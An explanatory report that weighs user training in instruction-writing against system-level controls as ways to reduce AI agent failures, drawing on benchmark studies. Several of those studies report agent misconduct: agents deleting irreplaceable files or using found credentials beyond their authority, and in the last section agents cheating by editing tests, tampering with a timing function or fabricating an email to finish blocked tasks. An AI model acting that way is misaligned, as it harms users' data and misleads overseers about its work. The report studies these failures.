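# Can Training Users to Write Better Instructions Reduce AI Agent Failures?

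## Agents, instructions and the case for training the people who write them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions to finish a task, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, rather than only answering questions. People direct agents in ordinary written language. An agent fails when it misses the user's goal or does something the user did not authorise, and a common reaction is to advise whoever wrote the instruction to write a better one next time. User training teaches people how to write these instructions. Whether an organisation should pay for it depends on why agents fail and how much users can influence those causes through what they write.

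### What reaches the agent

Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that produces text, with a set of tools attached. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model reads the user's request and the surrounding context, picks a tool and fills in its settings. The tool runs and its output goes back to the model, which then calls another tool, asks the user a question or gives a final response. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness or scaffolding, assembles the text the model reads and carries out the tool calls.

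Suppose an office manager at a small firm types "tidy up the old backups" to an agent that can work on the firm's file server. The model reads more than that instruction. There is usually a system prompt, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes as text that the developer supplies and the product includes by default at every use. There may also be a context file, which contains standing guidance that a coding agent reads at the start of each task. More than 60,000 open-source projects use one such format, AGENTS.md. Once the agent starts work, the model also reads whatever the tools return, in this case a long list of file names and dates.

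OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives these texts different levels of authority. OpenAI's rules override the developer's instructions, the developer's instructions override the user's, and text returned by a tool has no authority of its own. The document notes that users "may not be aware of any developer or system messages". An instruction that the office manager has never seen can therefore override the manager's request.

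An instruction is anything a user writes to tell an agent what to do or not do. This includes the typed request, later answers to the agent's questions, and any standing rules the user has put in a context file. The definition excludes the developer's system prompt, which training users will not improve.

### Why the agent has to guess

The office manager's request, "Tidy up the old backups", is underspecified, meaning it lacks information the agent needs to meet the user's goal. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviews failures on 33 simulated workplace tasks and sorts the missing information into four kinds. The office manager's request lacks all four.

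| Kind of information | What the agent lacks | In "tidy up the old backups" |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, and what counts as finished | Delete the files, compress them, or move them to cheaper storage? |
| Constraint | Thresholds, limits and exclusions | How old is "old"? Must some copies survive for the auditors? |
| Input | Which data, in which place | The server folder, the cloud copy, or both? |
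| Context | Background knowledge about the firm | One file holds the only copy of a former client's records |

Underspecification is similar to ambiguity, but ambiguity, as She and colleagues put it, belongs to language itself, while underspecification depends on what other information the agent has. If the firm's context file said that backups older than 90 days go to the archive drive and that nobody may delete any backups, the same five-word instruction might be enough.

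The agent could also seek clarification by asking the user for missing information before or during the work. According to Pu and colleagues, this interrupts the person, delays the work, and reduces confidence when questions come too often. OpenAI accepts in the *Model Spec* that confirming every step would often be impractical, so an effective assistant must sometimes act on its own and fill in missing details, with more caution where a mistake would be hard to undo. But the model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

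Agents often do not notice that an instruction is incomplete. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examined how research agents, which search for information and write up an answer, responded to incomplete requests. They either answered without recognising that anything was missing, stated an assumption and continued, or asked the user. The first response was the most common for every agent in the study. Agents may be less likely to notice a gap when an instruction uses a vague word such as "old" than when it omits the detail. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", agents often made confident wrong assumptions, but when the detail was deleted, agents could sometimes recognise the gap.

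### Three causes of failure, often in the same run

Suppose the agent deletes the only copy of the former client's records. One explanation is that nobody told the agent it was the only copy, and nothing on the server showed it. A fuller instruction would address this cause directly.

Another explanation is that the model made a mistake or ignored the user's instructions. If the office manager had written "keep everything for that client" and the agent had deleted the file anyway, the wording would hardly be the problem. In an example from She and colleagues, a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel, but the agent calls the payment tool and sends Daniel $30. Training the user to write better instructions would probably not have prevented that error.

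The last explanation is that the agent's surroundings allowed a harmful action, because its account could delete files permanently and the firm kept no second copy. The remedy is a system-level control, which is a protection built into the software or its surroundings that works whatever the user writes, such as limited permissions or backups. People easily confuse controls with instructions, because "never delete anything" can appear in either. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that in its coding agent, Claude Code, the model treats standing rules in a context file as "context, not enforced configuration", and that blocking an action regardless of what the model does requires a setting or a hook, a small program that runs before the action and can stop it.

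The backup case has all three causes. The office manager left out a fact, the model took an old date as proof that a file was disposable, and the account had permission to delete it. Fixing any one of these might have saved the records. The case is invented, but agents have made similar mistakes in tests. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) casually asked four agent products to clean up a five-file folder. It included an old backup with the only copy of a system's passwords and keys, and three of the four products deleted that backup.

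Researchers who classify failures have to decide how to handle such mixtures. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) annotated 170 failed runs by hand and sorted them into nine root causes, keeping under-specified user intent separate from ignored instructions and from system failure. They gave each run a single label, for the first step from which the agent did not recover. Yet in one of the systems they studied, 68% of the failed runs contained at least two failures. A single label makes counting possible, but it does not show which other repairs would also have saved the run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) instead recommends ruling out the test apparatus and the execution environment before blaming the agent, recording the whole chain of causes, and leaving the origin unresolved where it cannot be determined from the log.

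A better instruction, a better model or tighter permissions might each have prevented the same failure, so the shares of failures that these measures would prevent can add up to well over 100%. Showing that a better instruction would have prevented a failure does not by itself settle who should answer for the damage.

### The case for training, and a suspicion about it

One reason to train users is that they know things an agent can't look up. Only the office manager knows whether "tidy" means delete or archive, and even a better model won't find that on the server. Training is also cheaper than the alternatives. An employer pays for a teacher and some hours of staff time, and doesn't have to wait for a software company to change its product. There is also support for the idea that wording matters. Anthropic advises in its documentation that its model follows instructions more consistently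 when they are more specific and concise.

The skill should also carry across products. The U.S. Department of Labor's *AI Literacy Framework* (February 2026) lists "Direct AI Effectively" as one of its five content areas and describes it as knowing how to give an AI system the right context and write clear prompts. With coding agents, users can even reuse the same written instructions. OpenAI presents AGENTS.md as a portable way to give context to agents from different makers. Claude Code looks for a file with another name, but one added line makes it read the same text. A person who has learned to state a cut-off date and name the files to keep can do so in any of these products.

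But the argument from knowledge is weaker than it looks, because users can know their goal without knowing which parts of it the agent lacks. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) states that users "are rarely in a position to know what the model lacks", and Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AM-Bench* that users may not have the time or expertise to spell out goal, context and constraints. The office manager may not know that only one copy of the client's records exists. A course can teach users to ask whether anything is irreplaceable, but they would have to find the answer elsewhere.

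Training may also shift the burden of preventing failures from the few people who design agents to the many who use them. An employer that has paid for a course may be slower to ask why the product could delete files without confirmation. Some evidence does link failures to design. Qu and colleagues found that three products with permissive settings overstepped the user's authority in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% for a product that asks before continuing. The comparison included only one cautious product, so its other features may explain part of the gap, but differences in how users write do not. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) used 1,200 run records and traced the dominant failures to system prompts that did not specify the expected behaviour. It identified those classes of failure with a method designed to find ambiguity in prompts, which makes the result less surprising,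 but ordinary users cannot edit system prompts.

Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ASD (2026), lists both ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries among the causes of unexpected agent actions, in a notice about an agent that tampered with a gym's booking system. Its advice to individuals concerns access and oversight: keeping agents to low-risk tasks, withholding broad permissions, and having a person approve what they do. Huang and colleagues divide the work more evenly, asking users to make goals and constraints explicit, model developers to test their models on incomplete requests, and harness developers to build in clarification before any action that depends on an unsettled point. Training and redesign can be combined, but they compete for the same budget and attention, so the size of training's effect is worth estimating.

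### From a course to fewer failures

A course can reduce harm only if it changes what people know, that knowledge changes what they write, the writing changes what agents do, and the agents' behavior changes how much harm results. Any of these steps can fail. An office manager may pass the quiz and still type "tidy up the old backups", or may write a careful instruction only for the agent to disregard half of it. An agent may also delete the wrong file and have a nightly snapshot restore it, in which case preventing the deletion would have reduced harm very little. A study that measures quiz scores provides evidence only about knowledge, and one that grades written instructions doesn't show whether agents behave differently.

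A rough estimate of the effect on failures multiplies three shares:

R = s × g × a

R is the proportion by which failures fall, and s is the share of failures that an ideal instruction would prevent. The variable g is the share of the missing content that a trained writer supplies, counting only what the same person would have left out before the course. The variable a is the share of occasions on which people use the skill.

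Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ideal instruction would prevent half of all failures, that trained writers supply 30% of what was missing, and that they make the effort 40% of the time. Then R = 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.06, a relative reduction of 6% from the number of failures before. If the firm's agents used to fail in 200 of every 1,000 runs, they would now fail in 188, an absolute reduction of 1.2 percentage points, from 20% to 18.8%.

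Because the three shares multiply, the result can never exceed the smallest of them. Even a flawless course (g = 1) would raise the invented figure only to 20%, since people would still use what they had learned on only 40% of occasions. A system-level control does not face that limit, because it works whether or not anyone remembers the course.

The formula is crude and probably overstates the benefit of training. It assumes that each piece of missing content would prevent its own share of failures, but many tasks need several facts at once. Suppose saving the client's records requires both a cut-off date and a warning about that one file. If a trained writer has an independent 30% chance of including each, both appear only 9% of the time, and the estimate drops from 6% to 1.8%. Longer instructions can also do harm. Anthropic recommends keeping a context file under 200 lines because longer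 ones reduce adherence. However, people may reserve their care for dangerous tasks, in which case a small fall in the number of failures could mean a larger fall in harm.

Of the three shares, s is the upper limit on what any course can achieve. If the labels that Barke and colleagues assigned are reliable, s seems to depend heavily on the kind of work. They labelled under-specified intent as the root cause of a third of the failed runs in one setting and of none in two others.

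## How many failures a complete instruction could prevent

The annotators who labelled failed runs for Barke and colleagues had to judge afterwards whether a missing detail had caused each failure. An experiment can estimate s more directly. Researchers give the same task to the same agent twice, once with a complete instruction and once with facts missing, and count the failures each time. If F₁ is the failure rate with the incomplete instruction and F₂ the rate with the complete one, then

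s = (F₁ − F₂) / F₁

The failures that remain at F₂ have other causes, so training users to write better will not prevent them. In the experiments below, researchers trained no one. They changed the text given to agents and recorded what the agents did, so the results show only how the text affects agent behaviour.

### Deleting facts from tasks that agents can do

Pu and colleagues built their LHAW benchmark by damaging good instructions. They started with tasks on which agents already did reasonably well and had a language model label each piece of information as part of the goal, a constraint, an input or context. The model also scored each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (would a wrong value make the task fail?) and for guessability (could the agent recover the fact by itself?). These scores give each piece a priority for deletion:

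priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The name the user wants for an output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because the agent cannot guess it. The name of an input file scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because the agent might find it by listing the folder. The model then deleted one or two pieces of the instruction and tidied the grammar. In one spreadsheet task, an instruction to make the header cells sky blue became one to change their background colour.

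Pu and colleagues decided which deletions mattered by running agents several times on each damaged instruction, not by relying on these scores. An instruction is outcome-critical if every run fails, divergent if some runs succeed but the results vary, and benign if the agent fills the gap and reaches the same successful result every time. The researchers discarded deletions that had created a different valid task. For example, cutting the age range from "find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a request that an agent can still carry out.

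Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which agents choose and call outside software tools. It solved 100% of the tasks with complete instructions and 47% when facts were deleted from the instructions. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. When Opus had the incomplete instructions but could question a simulated user who knew the deleted facts, it solved 78%.

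The size of that fall depends heavily on how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept only tasks that Opus and two other models had solved with complete instructions, so Opus was bound to start at 100%. For MCP-Atlas, they also chose a mixture of 50 outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 20 benign instructions, with which Opus solved 14%, 73% and 90% of tasks, respectively. For SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair code in real software projects, the mixture was 31, 34 and 35. Applying that mixture to Opus's MCP-Atlas results would raise its overall success rate from 47% to 61%.

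The losses on SWE-Bench Pro were smaller. The average for four models fell from 91% to 73%, and asking questions raised it to 79%. The existing code probably helps, since it contains much evidence about what a repair should do. On simulated office tasks, the average fell from 66% to 30%, and asking questions recovered only 7 points.

On SWE-Bench Pro, all four models scored lowest (57% to 64%) on instructions that lacked part of the goal. On MCP-Atlas, Opus solved 37% of tasks whose instructions lacked a constraint, 41% of those that lacked an input and 42% of those that lacked part of the goal. It solved 92% of the tasks that lacked background context, but there were only 12 of them.

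Huang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 48 tasks with 20 combinations of model and harness. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with full information, 19.4% when context (which here includes the input files) was missing, and 12.5% when the goal was missing. When the instruction left out the rules about permitted actions, agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs, but success fell to zero because they broke rules they hadn't been told about. Across all the incomplete versions, agents failed in about 80% of runs, compared with 23.5% with full information, which makes s about 71%.

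The value of a complete instruction also varied between models. Of five models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the two best results with full information and the two worst without it. Switching models may therefore make the same writing skill more or less valuable to a firm.

### From a client's opening request to the full requirements

Most real requests are messier than instructions with one or two facts deleted. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) based 100 tasks on real software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000 in total. A language model used each client's opening request and later conversation with the freelancer to work out what the client needed, and two reviewers with industry experience checked the resulting tasks for consistency. This produced 512 requirements, about five per task. A task passed only if the finished software passed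 every test.

The researchers ran two models under three conditions. In the first, the agent had only the incomplete opening request and a folder of project files. In the second, it could first question a simulated client who knew all the requirements but did not volunteer them. In the third, it received all the requirements at the start.

| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna: tasks passed | GPT-5.6 Luna: requirements met | GLM-5.3 Flash: tasks passed | GLM-5.3 Flash: requirements met |
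|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening request only | 6% | 37.5% | 5% | 36.0% |
| Opening request and answers to its own questions | 49% | 82.7% | 39% | 77.8% |
| Complete requirements | 75% | 93.2% | 71% | 91.1% |

Luna failed 94 of the 100 tasks with only the opening request and 25 with complete requirements, so complete requirements removed 69 of the 94 failures (s = 73%). Luna's own questions removed 43 of the 94 (46%) without any improvement in the client's writing. For Flash, complete requirements removed 66 of 95 failures (69%), leaving 29, and its own questions removed 34 (36%).

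For a firm whose agent already asks questions, the relevant baseline is Luna's 51 failures, not 94. Complete requirements would prevent 26 of those 51, or about half, but the benefit falls from 69 percentage points to 26. These figures are rough because they come from only 100 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the 26-point benefit runs from 14 to 37 points.

The table also shows that a partly complete instruction may achieve little. Between the opening request and the answered questions, the share of requirements that Luna met rose by 45 points and the share of tasks it passed rose by 43. Complete requirements then added only 10.5 points to the requirements met but 26 to the tasks passed. Each task has about five requirements and missing one fails the task, so the last missing details raise the pass rate more than the earlier ones. A trained writer who supplies half of what was missing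 should expect well under half of the 69-point gain in tasks passed.

Even with complete requirements, models still made mistakes in carrying out the work. One task required the software to report an error if the historical data was malformed, and to return empty results if the data was valid but empty. After questioning the client, Luna explained this rule correctly in a separate test, but its code turned an invalid input into a valid empty list and reported no error. Across the nine models that Li and colleagues tested, 6% to 8% of all requirements had a correct explanation but failing code.

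The researchers ran the three-way comparison only with Luna and Flash, the cheapest of the nine models at about ten cents a task. GPT-6 Astra, the best of them, passed 67% of tasks after asking questions. For a model that strong, s could be higher or lower. The model should make fewer mistakes once it has the full requirements, which would raise s, but it may also guess more of those requirements from the opening request, which would lower s.

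### Why ordinary instructions leave less to gain

The figures of around 70% are upper limits, because in both experiments the researchers deliberately made requests incomplete, and each of those requests lacked something that mattered to the tests. An office's requests will be a mixture of complete and incomplete ones. Suppose that one request in ten is as bare as the opening requests in SWE-Clar and that the rest are already complete. At Luna's failure rates, 1,000 tasks would produce 94 failures from the 100 bare requests and 225 from the 900 complete ones, or 319 in total. Completing every request would reduce the total to 250, so s would be 69/319, or 22%. If half the requests were bare, s would be 58%.

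No real writer supplies every requirement, either. The complete requirements in SWE-Clar came from hindsight, since the researchers had the whole conversation and used the client's final decision wherever the client had changed their mind. In conversations where further requirements came up after the opening request, an average of 69% of those requirements appeared in the first quarter of the recorded period, and the rest came later. Some clients may have forgotten to mention a requirement, but others probably hadn't thought of it yet, and training can't help people write down decisions they haven't made.

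The effect was much smaller in an experiment that used instructions nobody had deliberately damaged. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) used 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work such as editing slides and changing settings. They gave GPT-5 each instruction and the program that grades the task, and had it add only the details that the program checks and the instruction left unclear. Three agents then attempted every task three times with each version of the instruction.

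| Agent | Successful runs, original instruction | Successful runs, clarified instruction | Share of failures removed (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 10% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 10% |

Clearer instructions also made agents more consistent. GPT-5 solved 45.4% of the tasks in all three attempts with the original wording and 57.6% with the clarified wording.

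Even these figures include some repairs that no user could have made. One original instruction clearly asked for the addresses of five self-service machines, but the grading program mistakenly accepted exactly three, so the clarified instruction asked for three.

GPT-5 also made mistakes when it rewrote the instructions, even though it could consult the grading program, which an employee doesn't have. It turned a request to brighten a dim picture into a request to darken it, because the grading function had a confusing name. The researchers corrected 25 of the 361 clarified instructions by hand. Of these, 20 had made the task impossible and 5 had made it too easy, in one case by including the web address that the agent was supposed to find.

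Some ambiguities become apparent only after the agent acts. One instruction asked for a note reading "APP" on a slide. Kimi reasonably added a comment, but the task called for speaker notes. When a simulated user pointed out such mismatches after failed attempts, Kimi's success rate reached 72.7%, compared with 62.3% when it was told only that it had failed and should try again. Both rates are higher than the 55.5% it achieved with the clarified instruction alone, but both allowed up to five retries. A quick correction after a first attempt may therefore help more than a longer instruction before it, if the first attempt does no harm.

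Whether s is 10% or 73% matters to anyone buying a course. The earlier example assumed that trained writers supply 30% of the missing content and use the skill 40% of the time. With those invented shares, the relative reduction in failures is about 9% if s is 73%, and 1% to 3% if s is between 10% and 25%.

Records of real coding sessions suggest that many users are not especially vague. *SWE-chat* (2026) sorted users' behaviour into types, and the most common was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal and corrects the agent's output in detail. Vague requesters, who leave decisions to the agent, were less common. Corrections are also instructions, so a user who leaves out a fact at first and supplies it in a correction may lose some time but still get the task done.

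*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 sessions for cases in which the agent's work departed from what the developer wanted. The most common cause, at 36.5%, was the agent's failure to follow an instruction it had been given. In another 4.3% of cases, the agent lost track of earlier constraints or decisions. The analysis could not determine the cause in 26.9% of cases, some of which may well involve missing information. The causes were judged from session logs, so some labels may be wrong, but the results fit the lower estimates of s better than the higher ones. The sessions also come from software developers, who may write more precise instructions than other office workers do.

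### Why more written guidance may not help

Two experiments found no measurable gain in success from additional guidance in context files.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four coding agents on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written context files. Compared with having no file, files generated by a language model lowered the average success rate by 0.5 points on the well-known projects and 2 points on the others, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant. The generated files raised the cost of running the agents by 20% and 23%, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

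The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a tool that manages software packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains the extra cost. But most of the files described the project's layout, and these descriptions did not help agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps, which they could already find by searching.

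The task descriptions in this experiment were also unusually good. For the 138 newer tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues had a language model turn each developer's notes into a detailed description with the expected behaviour and a precise specification, because many of the originals were too vague to test. The agents therefore already had most of what a complete instruction provides. The experiment shows that general guidance adds little to a good task description. This doesn't contradict the large gains in SWE-Clar, where the description was incomplete.

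Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared three arrangements: no context file, the full file supplied to the agent, and a set of pages the agent could look up when needed. Over 288 runs, Claude Code passed 53.3% of its attempts with no file and 55.6% with either the full file or the pages. OpenAI's Codex passed 58.8% with no file, 56.9% with the full file and 52.9% with the pages. The experiment covered only 17 tasks from three projects, so it could easily have missed a useful effect. Khatri calculates that detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks.

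Khatri also examined runs that had failed only a few tests and concluded that the agents knew enough about the project but lacked the skill to carry out the work. In one run, the software was supposed to renew its login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a refusal. In another, the agent built an entire code optimisation but introduced a bug. When Khatri repeated two of these near-misses with the real context file, the file never turned a failure into a pass.

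The conclusion about skill fits the faulty optimisation better than it fits the login token. A project's general guide probably wouldn't mention when to renew a token, but the person who requested the change could have written "renew the token before it expires". Khatri describes the gap in another near-miss as one of "exact behavioral specification", which the requester might also have supplied. These failures show the limits of a general guide, but a more precise request might still have prevented some of them.

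One file in Khatri's experiment did contain a fact that would take the agent a long time to discover, a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With that file, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about a quarter sooner, but it passed no more tasks. The finding comes from five tasks and an analysis that Khatri had not planned. It is consistent with Gloaguen and colleagues' advice that developers limit context files to requirements missing from the project's own documentation, such as unusual conventions.

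## What agents do when limits are stated and when they are not

An agent can finish its task and still do damage on the way. It may delete a file the user wanted to keep, or change a live system when the user meant the test copy. An action the user didn't authorise is an action-boundary violation, whether or not the task gets done. A benchmark that checks only the finished work can miss a violation or score it as a success. Training users could reduce violations if agents overstep mainly because limits are unstated, and if they keep to the limits users do state.

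### When the instruction leaves the target open

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called UnderSpecBench to test how vague instructions affect an agent's actions. It contains 69 routine jobs in running and maintaining software, such as deleting stale branches of a project, silencing a known alert or rolling back a release. They modelled each job on a documented accident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool.

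Within a job, the files, the tools and the correct action stay the same, and only the instruction changes. Instructions vary in how clearly they state the intended action (four levels), how precisely they identify the object (four levels), and whether they place the work on a contained system or on a shared or production system, where a mistake would spread. This gives 32 wordings per job and 2,208 instructions in all. The most precise wordings give the full name of a single item, while the least precise use a phrase such as "the old one", which fits several items.

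The agents worked in sealed containers with all requests for permission switched off. After each run, a program compared the files, command logs and simulated services with their state before the run. For every job, the researchers had listed which items the agent should change and which it had to leave alone. The program recorded a wrong target if the agent changed some other item, and overreach if it used a broader or more destructive command than the job needed, even on the right item. A run with either fault counted as overstepping. A run counted as a safe success if the agent did what the user intended and nothing more.

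| Product and model | Acted | Safe success | Overstepped | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 58% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

In this experiment, agents crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, which is the headline figure, and in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. Neither range estimates how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because only one of the 32 wordings was fully explicit. Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small, cheap models, and stronger ones may do better.

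Ji and colleagues conclude that vague instructions mainly make agents guess rather than stop short of the task. When the instruction named one exact item, agents acted in 70.9% of runs. With the vaguest description they still acted in 59.5%, a drop of only 11 points, although in most of those runs they had no good way of knowing which item the user meant. Among runs in which the agent acted, safe successes fell from 67.9% to 8.6%, and actions on a wrong target rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. In the logs, agents picked a plausible item from whatever they found nearby and went ahead without checking.

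Multiplying these rates shows that agents overstepped in about 23% of all runs with an exact target and about 54% of those with the vaguest one, so naming the item removed roughly 58% of the violations. This is encouraging for training, because naming the exact file, folder or server is a simple habit to teach, and Ji and colleagues say it takes less effort than anything else a user can do. However, the comparison is between two extremes, and someone who already writes "the April backup" has less to gain than someone who writes "the old one". The 23% also includes runs whose instructions were vague in other ways, so complete instructions would probably lead to fewer violations.

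Vagueness about the action did less harm. Among runs with an action, the share that succeeded safely fell from 50.9% when the instruction stated the action plainly to 29.4% when the instruction was vaguest about it. If only one item fits the description, an agent can often work out what the user wants done with it.

Mentioning danger barely changed how agents behaved. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction placed the work on a contained system and in 64.0% when it placed the same work on a shared or production system. Of the runs in which they acted, 42.4% and 43.0% respectively were safe successes. A user who adds only that the server is live has probably not made the agent more careful, because the warning doesn't identify which actions would be mistakes.

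Users can't rely on an agent's questions to make up for vague wording. Agents asked more often as the target became less certain, but this pattern did not hold as the intended action became less certain. Claude Code with Haiku asked in 30.2% of runs when the intent was clearest, 63.1% at the third level of vagueness and 49.6% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent that can see three candidate files can ask which one the user means, whereas a vague aim gives it nothing definite to ask about.

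Overreach also varied with the type of job. It occurred in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs on jobs that change one self-contained item, such as an issue in a tracker or a dependency of a project, compared with 59.8% on deployment and traffic jobs and 77.2% on infrastructure jobs. Settings for traffic or alerts affect many things at once, so an agent can start from the right item and still change far more than the user wanted. The same writing habit will therefore prevent more damage in some departments than in others.

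### When the instruction lists what is out of bounds

A user can set a limit by naming the right item or by writing down what the agent may not do. The Overeager Coding Agents study by Qu and colleagues tested the second method. They wrote 500 harmless requests and put traps in the agent's environment. A trap is an action that seems useful for the task but that the user never authorized. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to deploy a service to a test server, and the command history contains a database password. The agent falls into the trap if it searches that history and uses the password.

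The scenarios cover 24 kinds of overreach, and a cautious agent can complete every scenario without triggering a trap. Qu and colleagues also required that a scripted reckless agent trigger more traps than a scripted cautious one in every scenario. They ran 15 combinations of product and model, about 7,500 runs, again without requests for permission. One recorder logged shell commands, another logged the product's internal tool calls, and snapshots showed which files had changed. Fixed rules then determined whether the agent had triggered a trap.

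These rules tend to flag too many violations. Two people re-examined 50 runs, 25 of which the rules had flagged as violations. They agreed with 19 of those flags and found no violations that the rules had missed. The six false alarms all came from one kind of scenario, but the published rates are probably still somewhat too high.

Stating the limits prevented most violations in a separate set of 76 scenarios. Each scenario had two versions, identical except that one included a "Scope of consent" block stating what the user had authorised. Claude Code attempted both versions with three models. Without the block, the violation rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7, and from 3.9% to 15.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

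The set of 500 gives a much weaker result. Its instructions have no stated limit, a limit only hinted at in an accompanying file, or an explicit statement of what is out of scope. The violation rates for these three types were 14.4%, 12.2% and 11.8% for Claude Code with GLM-4.6, and 13.2%, 12.2% and 10.1% with MiniMax-M2.7. The rates were about 3 percentage points lower with an explicit limit than with none (18% and 23% in relative terms), but neither difference is statistically significant.

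The two results differ partly because of how Qu and colleagues chose the scenarios. They picked the 76 by hand and varied only the consent block. In the set of 500, they also varied the phrasing, file layout, number of distractions and traps, which makes it more like the range of real requests. Results from the small set also changed between versions. Without the consent block, the rate for Claude Code with MiniMax-M2.7 was 21.1% in the first version and 6.6% in the second. Qu and colleagues treat the larger set as the better guide to the average, and its results are consistent with a modest benefit or none.

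The consent block may still show what a careful writer can achieve. Qu and colleagues worried that an agent given a written scope only checks its actions against the text instead of working out the boundaries itself. That would undermine a test of judgement, but a user would be happy with it. Users would find it harder to write a scope that covers the traps in advance, because the researchers had set the traps themselves and knew what to cover.

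Some agents exceeded their limits even when those limits were stated. OpenHands was the most cautious of the four products overall, but in one run with an explicit statement of what was out of scope, OpenHands with GLM-4.6 deleted needed files while cleaning up an unfamiliar folder. It removed a file marked "do not delete" and a database script that the firm needed for compliance, and described the work as clearing temporary leftovers.

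Naming the target in UnderSpecBench helped more than listing exclusions did in the set of 500. The comparison is loose because the agents, jobs and measures differ, but a plausible reason for the gap is that a named target reduces the choice to one item, while a list of exclusions covers only what the writer thought of. If so, an office manager would do better to write "move these four folders to the archive drive" than "tidy up, but don't delete anything important".

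### When the instruction forbids cheating

Researchers have measured the effect of explicit prohibitions most directly on cheating, where an agent makes unfinished work look finished. The evaluation organisation METR reported in 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 had tampered with a timing function to fool the program that scored its work. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this kind of behaviour by altering the tests in programming tasks so that they contradict the written specification. A correct program fails these tests, so an agent whose program passes them has cheated.

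Zhong and colleagues tried several wordings. The loosest told the model to follow the specification, pass all the tests and not modify them. The strictest told it to look for flaws in the tests and, if it found one, to stop and explain the flaw rather than adapt the code to pass. On short problems, the strictest wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%. The wording did not significantly affect results on the original, possible tasks.

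Anthropic has run similar comparisons on newer models. In one test, the agent gets an impossible coding problem. In another, it uses a computer's graphical interface, and the testers have blocked the intended way to complete the task. For example, the user may ask the agent to forward an email that does not exist, and a cheating agent writes the email itself and sends it. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview cheated less than its predecessors and responded better to the wording of instructions. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of these results, lists the rates.

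| Model and task | Looser wording or none | Strict wording | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, short programming problems | 92% | 1% | Zhong and colleagues |
| GPT-5, repairs to real software projects | 66% | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.1, repairs to real software projects | 55% | 50% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6, impossible coding problems | 45.0% | 37.5% | *Reward Hacking* |
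| Claude Mythos Preview, impossible coding problems | 37.5% | 20.0% | *Reward Hacking* |
| Claude Opus 4.6, blocked computer tasks | 24.0% | 31.6% | *Reward Hacking* |
| Claude Mythos Preview, blocked computer tasks | 13.3% | 3.8% | *Reward Hacking* |

The fall from 92% to 1%, the figure that best supports training, is the exception in the table. On larger software projects, GPT-5 still cheated in more than half of its runs under the same strict approach. The rise for Opus 4.6 on blocked computer tasks may be due to chance, but it gives no evidence that the prohibition helped. Because none of these tasks can be completed honestly, the rates measure how agents respond to temptation, not how often they cheat in ordinary use.

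Even the loosest wording in ImpossibleBench banned modifying the tests, in capital letters. On the larger projects, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder broke that ban, and editing the tests made up more than 79% of their cheating. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, which meant they could cheat without modifying the tests. Some of their programs recognised the test and returned the expected answer, and others redefined when two values count as equal.

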